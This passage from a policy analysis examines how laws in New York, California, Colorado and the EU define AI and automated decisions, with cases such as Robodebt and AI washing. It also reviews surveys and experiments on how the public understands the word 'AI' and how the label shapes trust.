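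For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The employers were a random sample from a list of mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might, but did not apply. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the study found 14 audits and 12 notices. In the whole sample, 18 employers (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) a notice.

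An outsider can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance* and list seven possible reasons for a missing document, only some of which are violations. They therefore don't conclude that 95% of employers were ignoring the law.

| Possible reason | Does it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
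| It uses one but has decided that the definition doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the definition covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It had a covered tool audited but kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
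| It published the documents where the students didn't find them | Possibly, since the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The study also asked the employers directly. Only 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence that many audits were missing because the law did not cover the employers, or because they at least believed it did not. But the evidence is weak, because employers that knew they were breaking the law had little reason to reply, and "does not apply" could mean that a company had no tool or that it had one and gave the score slightly less weight than the interview.

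A few individual cases are more informative than the totals. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed what a company did, but counting published audits does not distinguish it from a violation.

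Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant tracking software. The gap is suggestive, but the second figure doesn't measure how many companies needed an audit, because tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants, and a large company may not use it to score them for jobs in New York.

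### The published audits and the state's check

The audits that did appear look reassuring. Their main statistic is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8.

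Those results probably overstate how fair the tools are. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, so a lawyer may well advise that breaking Local Law 144 is cheaper. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many applicants don't give their sex or race, and that tools that appear to pass could often be below 0.8, depending on the sex and race of those applicants. Nobody can therefore tell from these records whether the law has reduced discrimination.

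The New York State Comptroller's auditors, who had better access to the city's own work, called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate reports that the city department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 potential ones. Both applied the same definition, so most of the difference must come from how thoroughly they looked.

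The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Auditors made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints, and the city routed only three correctly. Applicants who never learn that software scored them would not know to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

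The 17 cases are only potential violations, but they suggest that the definition alone doesn't explain the low numbers. Some employers probably weren't covered by the law, and others were probably breaking it without much risk. The proportions will stay unknown unless the city requires employers to file their reasons when they decide that the law doesn't cover a tool.

### California narrows its definition

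California's privacy agency changed its definition of *automated decisionmaking technology* before any company had to comply, and estimated the effect of the change. Its rules give people some rights over this technology, including a right to opt out, with exceptions. With each new draft, software had to play a larger role in a decision to meet the definition.

| Version | What the technology has to do |
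|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Facilitate human decisions "in whole or in part" |
| November 2024 proposal | Replace human decisions or substantially facilitate them, as a "key factor" |
| Final rules, July 2025 | Replace human decisions or substantially replace them |

National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the first change. Under the final wording, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, technology "substantially" replaces a human decision if the business uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

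Staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025) in May estimated that at most 10% of the businesses under the state's privacy law would have to follow the revised automated-decision rules, and that the cost of those rules would fall by 83%. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts 52,326 businesses under the privacy law, so 10% is about 5,200.

LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that first-year costs fell from $834 million to $143 million, or by 83%. First-year costs for the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits, fell by about 64%, so LAist's figures seem to cover only the automated-decision rules. LAist also reports that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply, which is true only if the earlier draft covered every business. The agency had modelled three scenarios, in which the draft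 covered 25%, 50% or 100% of businesses. If it covered 25%, a fall to 10% is a cut of 60%.

Even the smallest of these cuts is large, but the new definition was not the only cause. The agency also limited the rules to "significant decisions" about people and removed behavioural advertising from them, which targets people using profiles of their online activity. Staff said the earlier scenarios had made sense because the draft included such advertising, so removing it may have mattered more than rewording the definition. They also called the estimate preliminary and said they had little time to prepare it. No one can yet check this forecast of coverage against what businesses do, because they have until January 2027 to comply.

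Critics told LAist that employers could now escape the rules by claiming that an algorithm only advises a human. New York has a similar problem, but escaping the rules honestly is harder in California. A New York employer can fall outside the definition by changing a weight in a formula, while a California employer needs a competent person who actually reviews the cases, which is much of what the rules were meant to achieve. It is unclear whether anyone will check that this person does more than click "approve".

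The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, which had closely followed the OECD's, because it was no longer necessary, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. One member of the public worried that companies would now claim their algorithms were "actually AI and therefore exempt". The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI. The worry was probably unfounded, and it reverses the usual concern that a company will escape regulation by saying its software is not AI.

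### Colorado cuts the duties

Colorado's 2024 AI Act left no compliance records. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and the attorney general then said he would not enforce it while new legislation was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The law that replaced it in May 2026 followed a bipartisan committee's recommendations.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law removes many of the old duties, including impact assessments. Whether it also narrows the definition is less clear. It covers more kinds of software than the old Act, since a program no longer has to be AI, but its list of covered decisions is slightly shorter because legal services are gone. It also requires a slightly closer link between software and decision. Under the 2024 Act, an output had to assist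 a decision and be capable of altering it, while under the new law it must be more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the law still applies broadly, which seems right.

The New York competitor that gave the résumé score 35% of the weight and the interview 40% would therefore get different results depending on where it was hiring, even though the software and the applicant's position would be the same. New York's law doesn't cover its tool. California's rules don't either, if the hiring manager understands the score, considers it alongside the other evidence and can overrule it. Colorado's law probably does, because a score with that much weight will change who gets some of the jobs.

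### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme did more documented harm than most AI systems, using arithmetic that a child could follow. From July 2015 to November 2019 it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits by comparing their reported income with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records showed income over longer periods, so the scheme spread it evenly:

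assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore assumes they earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, when they earned nothing and correctly reported it, and so produces a debt they don't owe. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits often don't have.

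In July 2023, the official inquiry's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese. According to RNZ (2025), the inquiry found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides. A further settlement of A$475 million in September 2025 would bring the government's total cost for repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

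Many definitions of AI would not cover the program that calculated the debts. The EU's recital 12 and the White House budget office's instructions to American agencies would probably both exclude it, because people chose the rule and wrote it down. California's rules would not cover it because they apply only to businesses. A government agency would fall outside them even if it used the most advanced model to calculate the debts.

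One conclusion is that lawmakers should define AI broadly enough to include simple programs. The EU's abandoned 2021 list of techniques would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging, and could have brought a scheme like it under the high-risk duties to test the program and keep a person in charge. Testing would probably have helped, because comparing a few hundred of the calculated debts with people's payslips would have exposed the error. A definition that includes dividing by 26 also includes most spreadsheets, but that matters less in a law like the EU's, which imposes heavy duties only on certain uses.

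The other conclusion is that the law should regulate automated decisions and leave AI out of the definition. The Royal Commission leaned towards this view and wanted more oversight of automated decisions. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

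For harms like this one, the second approach seems better. Someone with a false debt needs an explanation and a way to appeal, whether the error came from an average or a neural network, and a law about decisions applies in either case. But Robodebt is poor evidence that a new definition of any kind would have been enough. The scheme already broke the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises, yet the government ran it for more than four years.

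### Selling software as AI, and denying that it is

Companies have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI to investors and customers. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced its first cases over this practice, known as *AI washing*. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely described their use of AI. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the Commission found that it didn't have that capability.

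In a more extreme case, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed users' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did it by hand. Neither case depended on a careful legal definition of AI. In both, according to the authorities, the software didn't do what investors had been told it did.

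The EU's AI Act creates the opposite incentive, because a company that describes its product as ordinary statistics may avoid the Act altogether. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, make this easier to argue for some simple prediction tools. No well-documented case seems to have emerged since then of a company reclassifying a product to escape the Act. This is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started and companies have had little to gain so far. A company that decides its software isn't AI also doesn't have to announce it.

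AI washing is easier to detect than a quiet decision that a tool isn't covered by the law, because the company has to make its claim in public, where an investor or a former employee can compare it with the product. The decision may exist only in a lawyer's memo. Regulators could still compare it with the company's advertising, which may describe the same tool to customers as AI.

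## What people mean by "AI": the surveys

A statute defines AI for the people who apply it, but a pollster who asks people whether AI worries them usually lets them decide what the term means. Each person is therefore judging whatever they pictured. Someone who imagines a rogue robot and someone who imagines a tool for writing emails may both answer "somewhat concerned", and the pollster will count them together.

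More precise terms might not help much. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours that she keeps jargon out of survey questions because many respondents would struggle to follow it. Most people have at least heard of "AI", so most pollsters use it.

### Machines that move or talk

The best evidence on what people meant by "AI" before chatbots is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans that Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. They randomly gave each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") without defining it, and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten in fact used AI or machine learning.

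The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that, among respondents asked about "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or film and book recommendations. The technologies that most respondents recognised as AI all move or talk, while the ones they missed run inside websites.

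The choice of term affected the answers for every one of the ten technologies except social robots. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that people given "automation" ticked about one more technology on average than those given "AI", and people given "robotics" ticked about half a technology fewer. "Machine learning" produced almost the same total as "AI". Only 9% of the British public had heard of machine learning in 2017, so many respondents probably guessed from the products listed.

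Some of the low figures reflect carelessness. Only 68% of the people given "robotics" ticked industrial robots, although the word itself points to robots, and people who spent unusually little or unusually much time on the survey were more likely to miss such items. But carelessness would lower the figures for drones and search engines alike, so it doesn't explain why fewer people ticked search engines. Zhang and Dafoe suggest the AI effect, since these services were already commonplace. A simpler explanation is that most people never knew how a search engine works, and so never counted it as AI.

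Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the choice of word changed people's attitudes. They asked a third of the sample whether AI requires careful management, a third whether robots do, and a third about both together. Overall, 82% agreed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large label effect, but the statement was so mild that a large majority accepted it whatever it was about, which left little room for a difference.

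In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, Pew tested whether about 11,000 adults could recognise uses of AI. Each of six multiple-choice questions listed several uses of technology, and people had to pick the one that relied on AI. Only 30% got all six right. People did best on fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep (68%) and worst on email services that sort out spam (51%). Spam filters are among the oldest everyday uses of machine learning, so the low score fits the AI effect, though again people may never have known that the filters use AI.

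### After chatbots

More recent surveys have mostly measured use rather than recognition. The Center for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI?* describes the change as people using AI tools knowingly and at scale for the first time. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 27% said they had never used it at all, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

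The people who told NORC they never used AI had very likely used a search engine or a map that week, but presumably thought the question was about chatbots and similar tools. A 2018 survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite found that 85% of Americans used products containing AI, because its questions named the products, such as navigation apps and streaming services. The lower figures since then don't mean that fewer people use AI now.

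Experts use the word "AI" more broadly than the public does. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, and also surveyed people who work on AI. Among the experts, 79% thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Researchers and municipal employees differed in a similar way over licence plate readers, which only the researchers called AI. So a law covering all AI, as the EU's definition nearly does, covers many things that its supporters may not have had in mind when they told a pollster they wanted AI regulated.

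Some pollsters now ask specifically about generative AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked Americans about "Gen AI", and 40% thought it very or extremely risky for society, but 23% thought it that risky for themselves. Fewer than 30% believed that such systems can operate in the public's best interest. The narrower term excludes spam filters and driverless cars, but respondents can still picture anything from a homework helper to a deepfake generator.

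### Tools, brains and thieves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people more directly how they picture AI. They recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with about a thousand taking part in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Respondents read that people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts, and then answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?"

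After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors. They used software to group similar ones, merged and named the groups by hand, and ended up with 20.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | A typical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A clever calculator |
| Brain | 10% | An external brain for solving problems |
| Search engine | 9% | Google pretending to be a person |
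| Assistant | 8% | A helper who sometimes makes mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | A thinking machine without feelings |
| Computer | 7% | Software that handles a lot of data |
| God | 1% | Something that knows everything |
| Thief | 0.5% | Something that copies people's work |

No single picture of AI dominates, so a poll about "AI" combines judgements about quite different things. Few people described AI in a frightening way. The robots they mentioned included the Terminator, 2% of answers described a form of life that grows and might get beyond human control, and only 57 people called AI a thief. This is partly because the question asked how AI works, which invites people to describe a mechanism. Asking what AI might do would probably have produced more frightening answers.

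People's metaphors for AI also changed over the period. Comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer, while comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score each metaphor and found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. These scores are rough, and one participant's "It grinds my gears" was counted as warm. But the change in the metaphors themselves is consistent with the scores, as one would expect when more people were talking to chatbots.

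The metaphors people use for AI help predict their attitudes towards it. Age, gender, race and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the total rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it much less. Cheng and colleagues describe the metaphors and scores as strong predictors, which is generous because about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

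The study can't show that people's metaphors for AI cause their attitudes toward it, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Participants also gave their metaphors before answering the questions about trust, so choosing a hostile one may have lowered the trust they then reported. Human-like metaphors were associated with slightly more trust overall, but women used them more than men did and trusted AI less.

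In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier review of surveys from around the world, Zhang (2021) concluded that the public tends to think of AI as human-like while AI researchers do not. The metaphors only partly support this, since about a quarter of the answers were tools, search engines and computers. Krafft and colleagues found that policy documents mostly compared AI with humans, so their writers may have pictured something more human than many members of the public do.

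### The effect of a middle option

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from that year. All five used random samples, unlike the many polls of volunteers who sign up online. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive.

The gap between negative and positive answers depended heavily on the options people were given. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. In May, Bentley University and Gallup also asked 3,270 adults online about harm and good, but offered a middle answer. Semafor reported that only 9% were positive and nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by about 1.6 to one in the first poll and by more than four to one in the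 second, so a campaigner and an AI company could each quote a true figure and give quite different impressions.

Other polls with a middle option follow the same pattern. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. When Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

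Across the five surveys, different answer options changed the share of Americans who expressed a negative view of AI, and even the ratio of negative to positive views, but negative views were always more common. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But all five surveys used the term "AI", so they can't show whether the result would hold if the technology were called something else.

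Pew has changed its wording once, which comes closer to a change of name. In November 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It now just asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew Research Center reports the results as one trend:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
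| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

"Computer programs" sounds less threatening than "AI", so Pew's old wording may have slightly lowered concern in 2021. But nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, so events seem to explain it better than Pew's wording does.

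Tracking answers to the same question over time is generally safer than comparing levels across different polls, though pollsters can disagree about trends too. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. The Bentley-Gallup figure rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%. Pew's figure for people who are more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved. People may have come to expect more harm from AI without becoming much more concerned about it, or the gap may come from differences in sampling.

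### "AI", "future AI" and "superintelligence"

Polls on the more serious risks ask about different things. In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked whether AI technology is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

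| Thing named | Pollster | Sample and dates (all 2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI technology in the US | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | 64% say it is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Future AI systems | Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that they could threaten human survival |
| AI | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | 27% think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI |
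| Superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, late September | 58% oppose companies building it |

The table doesn't test the prediction from Slovic's work that "superintelligence" should worry people most, because each pollster asked for a different judgement. Thinking that AI is developing too fast is a mild opinion that many enthusiasts could share, while opposing the construction of a whole class of machines is a strong one. The figures are highest for "future AI", followed by "AI" and then "superintelligence", but this order doesn't show which term frightens people most.

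The Quinnipiac and Argument polls both asked about AI ending humanity, yet their results differ by 46 percentage points, which shows how much the question alone can matter. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and its phrase "could potentially" sets a low bar, while The Argument asked about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be very concerned but should still answer that it is unlikely. Risk perception includes both how likely and how severe people think a harm is, and the two questions capture different parts of it. Neither measures how much the harm preoccupies people. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% named it and thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name it.

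Poll results also depend on when people were asked. Quinnipiac noted that its September poll followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by early October even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The Argument's poll was over by early June. Opinion can also change in one group and not in another. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups presumably heard much the same vocabulary, so the words alone are unlikely to explain that change.

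According to Mousicos, Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as a system that outperforms people at almost everything, from science to strategy and persuasion. In the same survey, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. A person can reasonably oppose building such a system and be happy with a chatbot, so a difference between the two answers may be due entirely to the systems described, not to how the word sounds.

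In an earlier poll, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure has the further problem of combining people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, the distinction that divided Gary Marcus from the sponsors of the Sanders bill.

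When pollsters offer slowing down as a separate answer, many people choose it. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, and 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A CBS News poll that month found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most respondents nevertheless worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

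Misuse by people may worry the public more than AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This fits the metaphors quite well, because someone who pictures AI as a tool or an assistant will naturally ask who is using it, but can still worry that a future system will be something else. The connection is only a guess, since the two findings come from different people, two or more years apart.

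Zhang and Dafoe's survey avoids some of these problems because the same people judged two kinds of AI on the same day. They first read a definition of AI with five examples of its use, and 41% supported developing it while 22% opposed it. Later they answered the same question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Average support was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, and 12% thought the impact of such machines would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

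People still gave modestly less support to a more advanced kind of AI when the sample, date and answer options were the same. This drop can't be attributed to the label, because the second question changed the machine as well as its name, and people had good reason to judge a more powerful machine differently. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies only the name.

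## Experiments that change only the word

To measure a label effect, experimenters show participants the same text but randomly vary the name it uses for the technology. Random assignment spreads anxious people, programmers and readers of that morning's headlines across the groups, so a difference between the groups' average answers comes either from the name or from luck.

Chance affects the results less when groups are larger. Suppose answers on a seven-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 1.3 (roughly how far a typical answer is from the average), and 43 people read each name. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.3 × √(2/43), or about 0.28 points, and researchers usually want a difference about twice that large before they take it seriously. This experiment would often miss a label effect of half a point. To have a good chance of detecting an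 effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people per name.

Even a large experiment like this measures only what volunteers answer within minutes of reading a short text. It can't show whether their attitude lasts a week or changes how they vote. It also reveals little about officials, who usually read a file about a system as well as its name. Outside experiments, people hear several names for the same machine, often from people who disagree about it. Repetition could strengthen a label's effect, or competing names could cancel it.

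### Ten names for decision-making software

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran the most thorough test in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). They had noticed that studies of attitudes to decision-making software use many different names for it, and they suspected that the names affected the findings. They tested ten terms from earlier research in two experiments with English-speaking volunteers, more than three-quarters of them British.

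In the first, each of 397 people saw one term and rated it on scales from 1 to 5, for example by agreeing or disagreeing that "an algorithm" is controllable by humans. The averages were:

| Term | Complex | Controllable | Familiar | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Machine learning | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
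| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Decision support system | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Technical system | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54 | 1.74 | 3.88 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 1.65 | 4.23 |

The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% in tangibility (how clearly people pictured a shape). It explained 18% for competence, 14% each for controllability and human-likeness, and 11% for complexity. Some of these effects are large, but not all are errors of judgement, because a computer really is more familiar and tangible than a statistical model. Participants read no description of any software, so the experiment shows what each word brings to mind. It doesn't show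 that people judge the same system differently under two names.

Langer and colleagues' experiment is still useful for checking the predictions from Slovic's work on dread and the unknown. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as less familiar than "algorithm", as predicted, and also as more human-like and more competent. But the differences in complexity and controllability between those two terms were small enough to be due to chance, and participants rated robots as significantly more controllable than AI. The experiment supports the idea that "AI" sounds stranger than "algorithm", but it provides little evidence about dread because none of the scales asked about harm. The familiarity rating is also out of date, since it was collected before ChatGPT came out.

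The same participants then compared the software with a human on 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather, recommending purchases and diagnosing mental illness. The name made no detectable difference. No term's average differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, whereas the averages for the easiest and hardest tasks were 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suspect that the explicit comparison with a person led participants to treat every term as just "not a human".

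### One description, six names

The second experiment is a much better test of a label effect, because the 622 participants read a sentence or two about what the software did. In one version, it used data on past breakdowns to assign a factory worker called Chris to check machine parts. In the other, it evaluated Chris's performance in a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. Within each version, only the decision-maker changed, and it was either software with one of six names or a human manager. Between 40 and 48 people read each combination of version and decision-maker, and they rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7.

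| Decision-maker | Trust: evaluating calls | Fairness: evaluating calls | Trust: assigning checks | Fairness: assigning checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 | 5.89 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 | 5.67 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 | 5.56 |
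| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.96 |

When the software evaluated calls, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than an "artificial intelligence". That is nearly one standard deviation, which is large for a change of name. They trusted an "algorithm" 0.58 points more than an "artificial intelligence", a bit under half a standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps in perceived fairness were similar or somewhat smaller.

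The result for "sophisticated statistical model" is fairly solid, but the others are less so. Langer and colleagues compared five names with "artificial intelligence" on three measures, and chance alone would produce about one apparent effect in those 15 comparisons. The effects for "algorithm" and "robot" only narrowly pass the usual significance threshold. They would probably fail a correction for multiple tests like the one the Center for the Governance of AI describes for Zhang and Dafoe's four randomly assigned terms. "Sophisticated" is also a compliment, which none of the other names contains. The compliment may not explain much, though, since people in the first experiment rated the sophisticated statistical model the least competent of all ten.

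In the factory, the pattern partly reversed. "Statistical model" became the least trusted of the six names, and "algorithm" dropped below "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe the advantage of these names as an overall effect, but the regression figures they cite apply only to the call centre. There seems to be no general ranking of names from reassuring to alarming.

The researchers tentatively suggest that names matter more when people already object to what the software does. In the call centre, trust varied by 1.19 points depending on the name, but in the factory, where hardly anyone objected to the software, it varied by only 0.68. If they are right, the choice between "AI" and "algorithm" would matter more in an argument about software that ranks job applicants than in one about spam filters. But in both experiments the task had a much larger effect than the name.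 People trusted "artificial intelligence" twice as much in the factory as in the call centre.

The names did not affect scores for procedural justice, which averaged answers to seven questions about whether the process was fair. Differences on single questions may have cancelled out in the average. The name also had little chance to affect some answers. For example, one question asked whether Chris had been able to appeal, which no version of the text mentioned.

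### Does the effect replicate?

Langer and colleagues took the two stories about Chris from an earlier experiment by Lee, so their second study is also a partial replication. In Lee's experiment, which used the word "algorithm", people trusted the algorithm less than a human manager to evaluate work, but not noticeably less to assign it. In the second study, the result for evaluation held under all six names, but the result for assignment held only for "computer program" and "robot". Langer and colleagues conclude that a researcher's choice of word could determine whether a finding replicates.

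This is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. One of the four names that failed was "algorithm", the word Lee used, so something other than vocabulary must explain at least that failure. The trust gap between "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" in the factory was 0.34 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of fewer than 50 people. The ranking of names is also inconsistent across other experiments. Lee's participants preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues' participants preferred "AI technology" to humans for a similar task, university admissions. If the name explains the difference, "AI" was the more reassuring word there, the opposite of its effect in the call centre.

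### Tools, artists and companions

Experimenters have also changed the whole description of a system to make it sound more or less human. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A machine learning program had generated the image, and Christie's told buyers that the portrait "was created by an artificial intelligence". Obvious, the Paris art collective that selected and printed the image, kept the money and gave none to Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code it seems to have reused with light changes.

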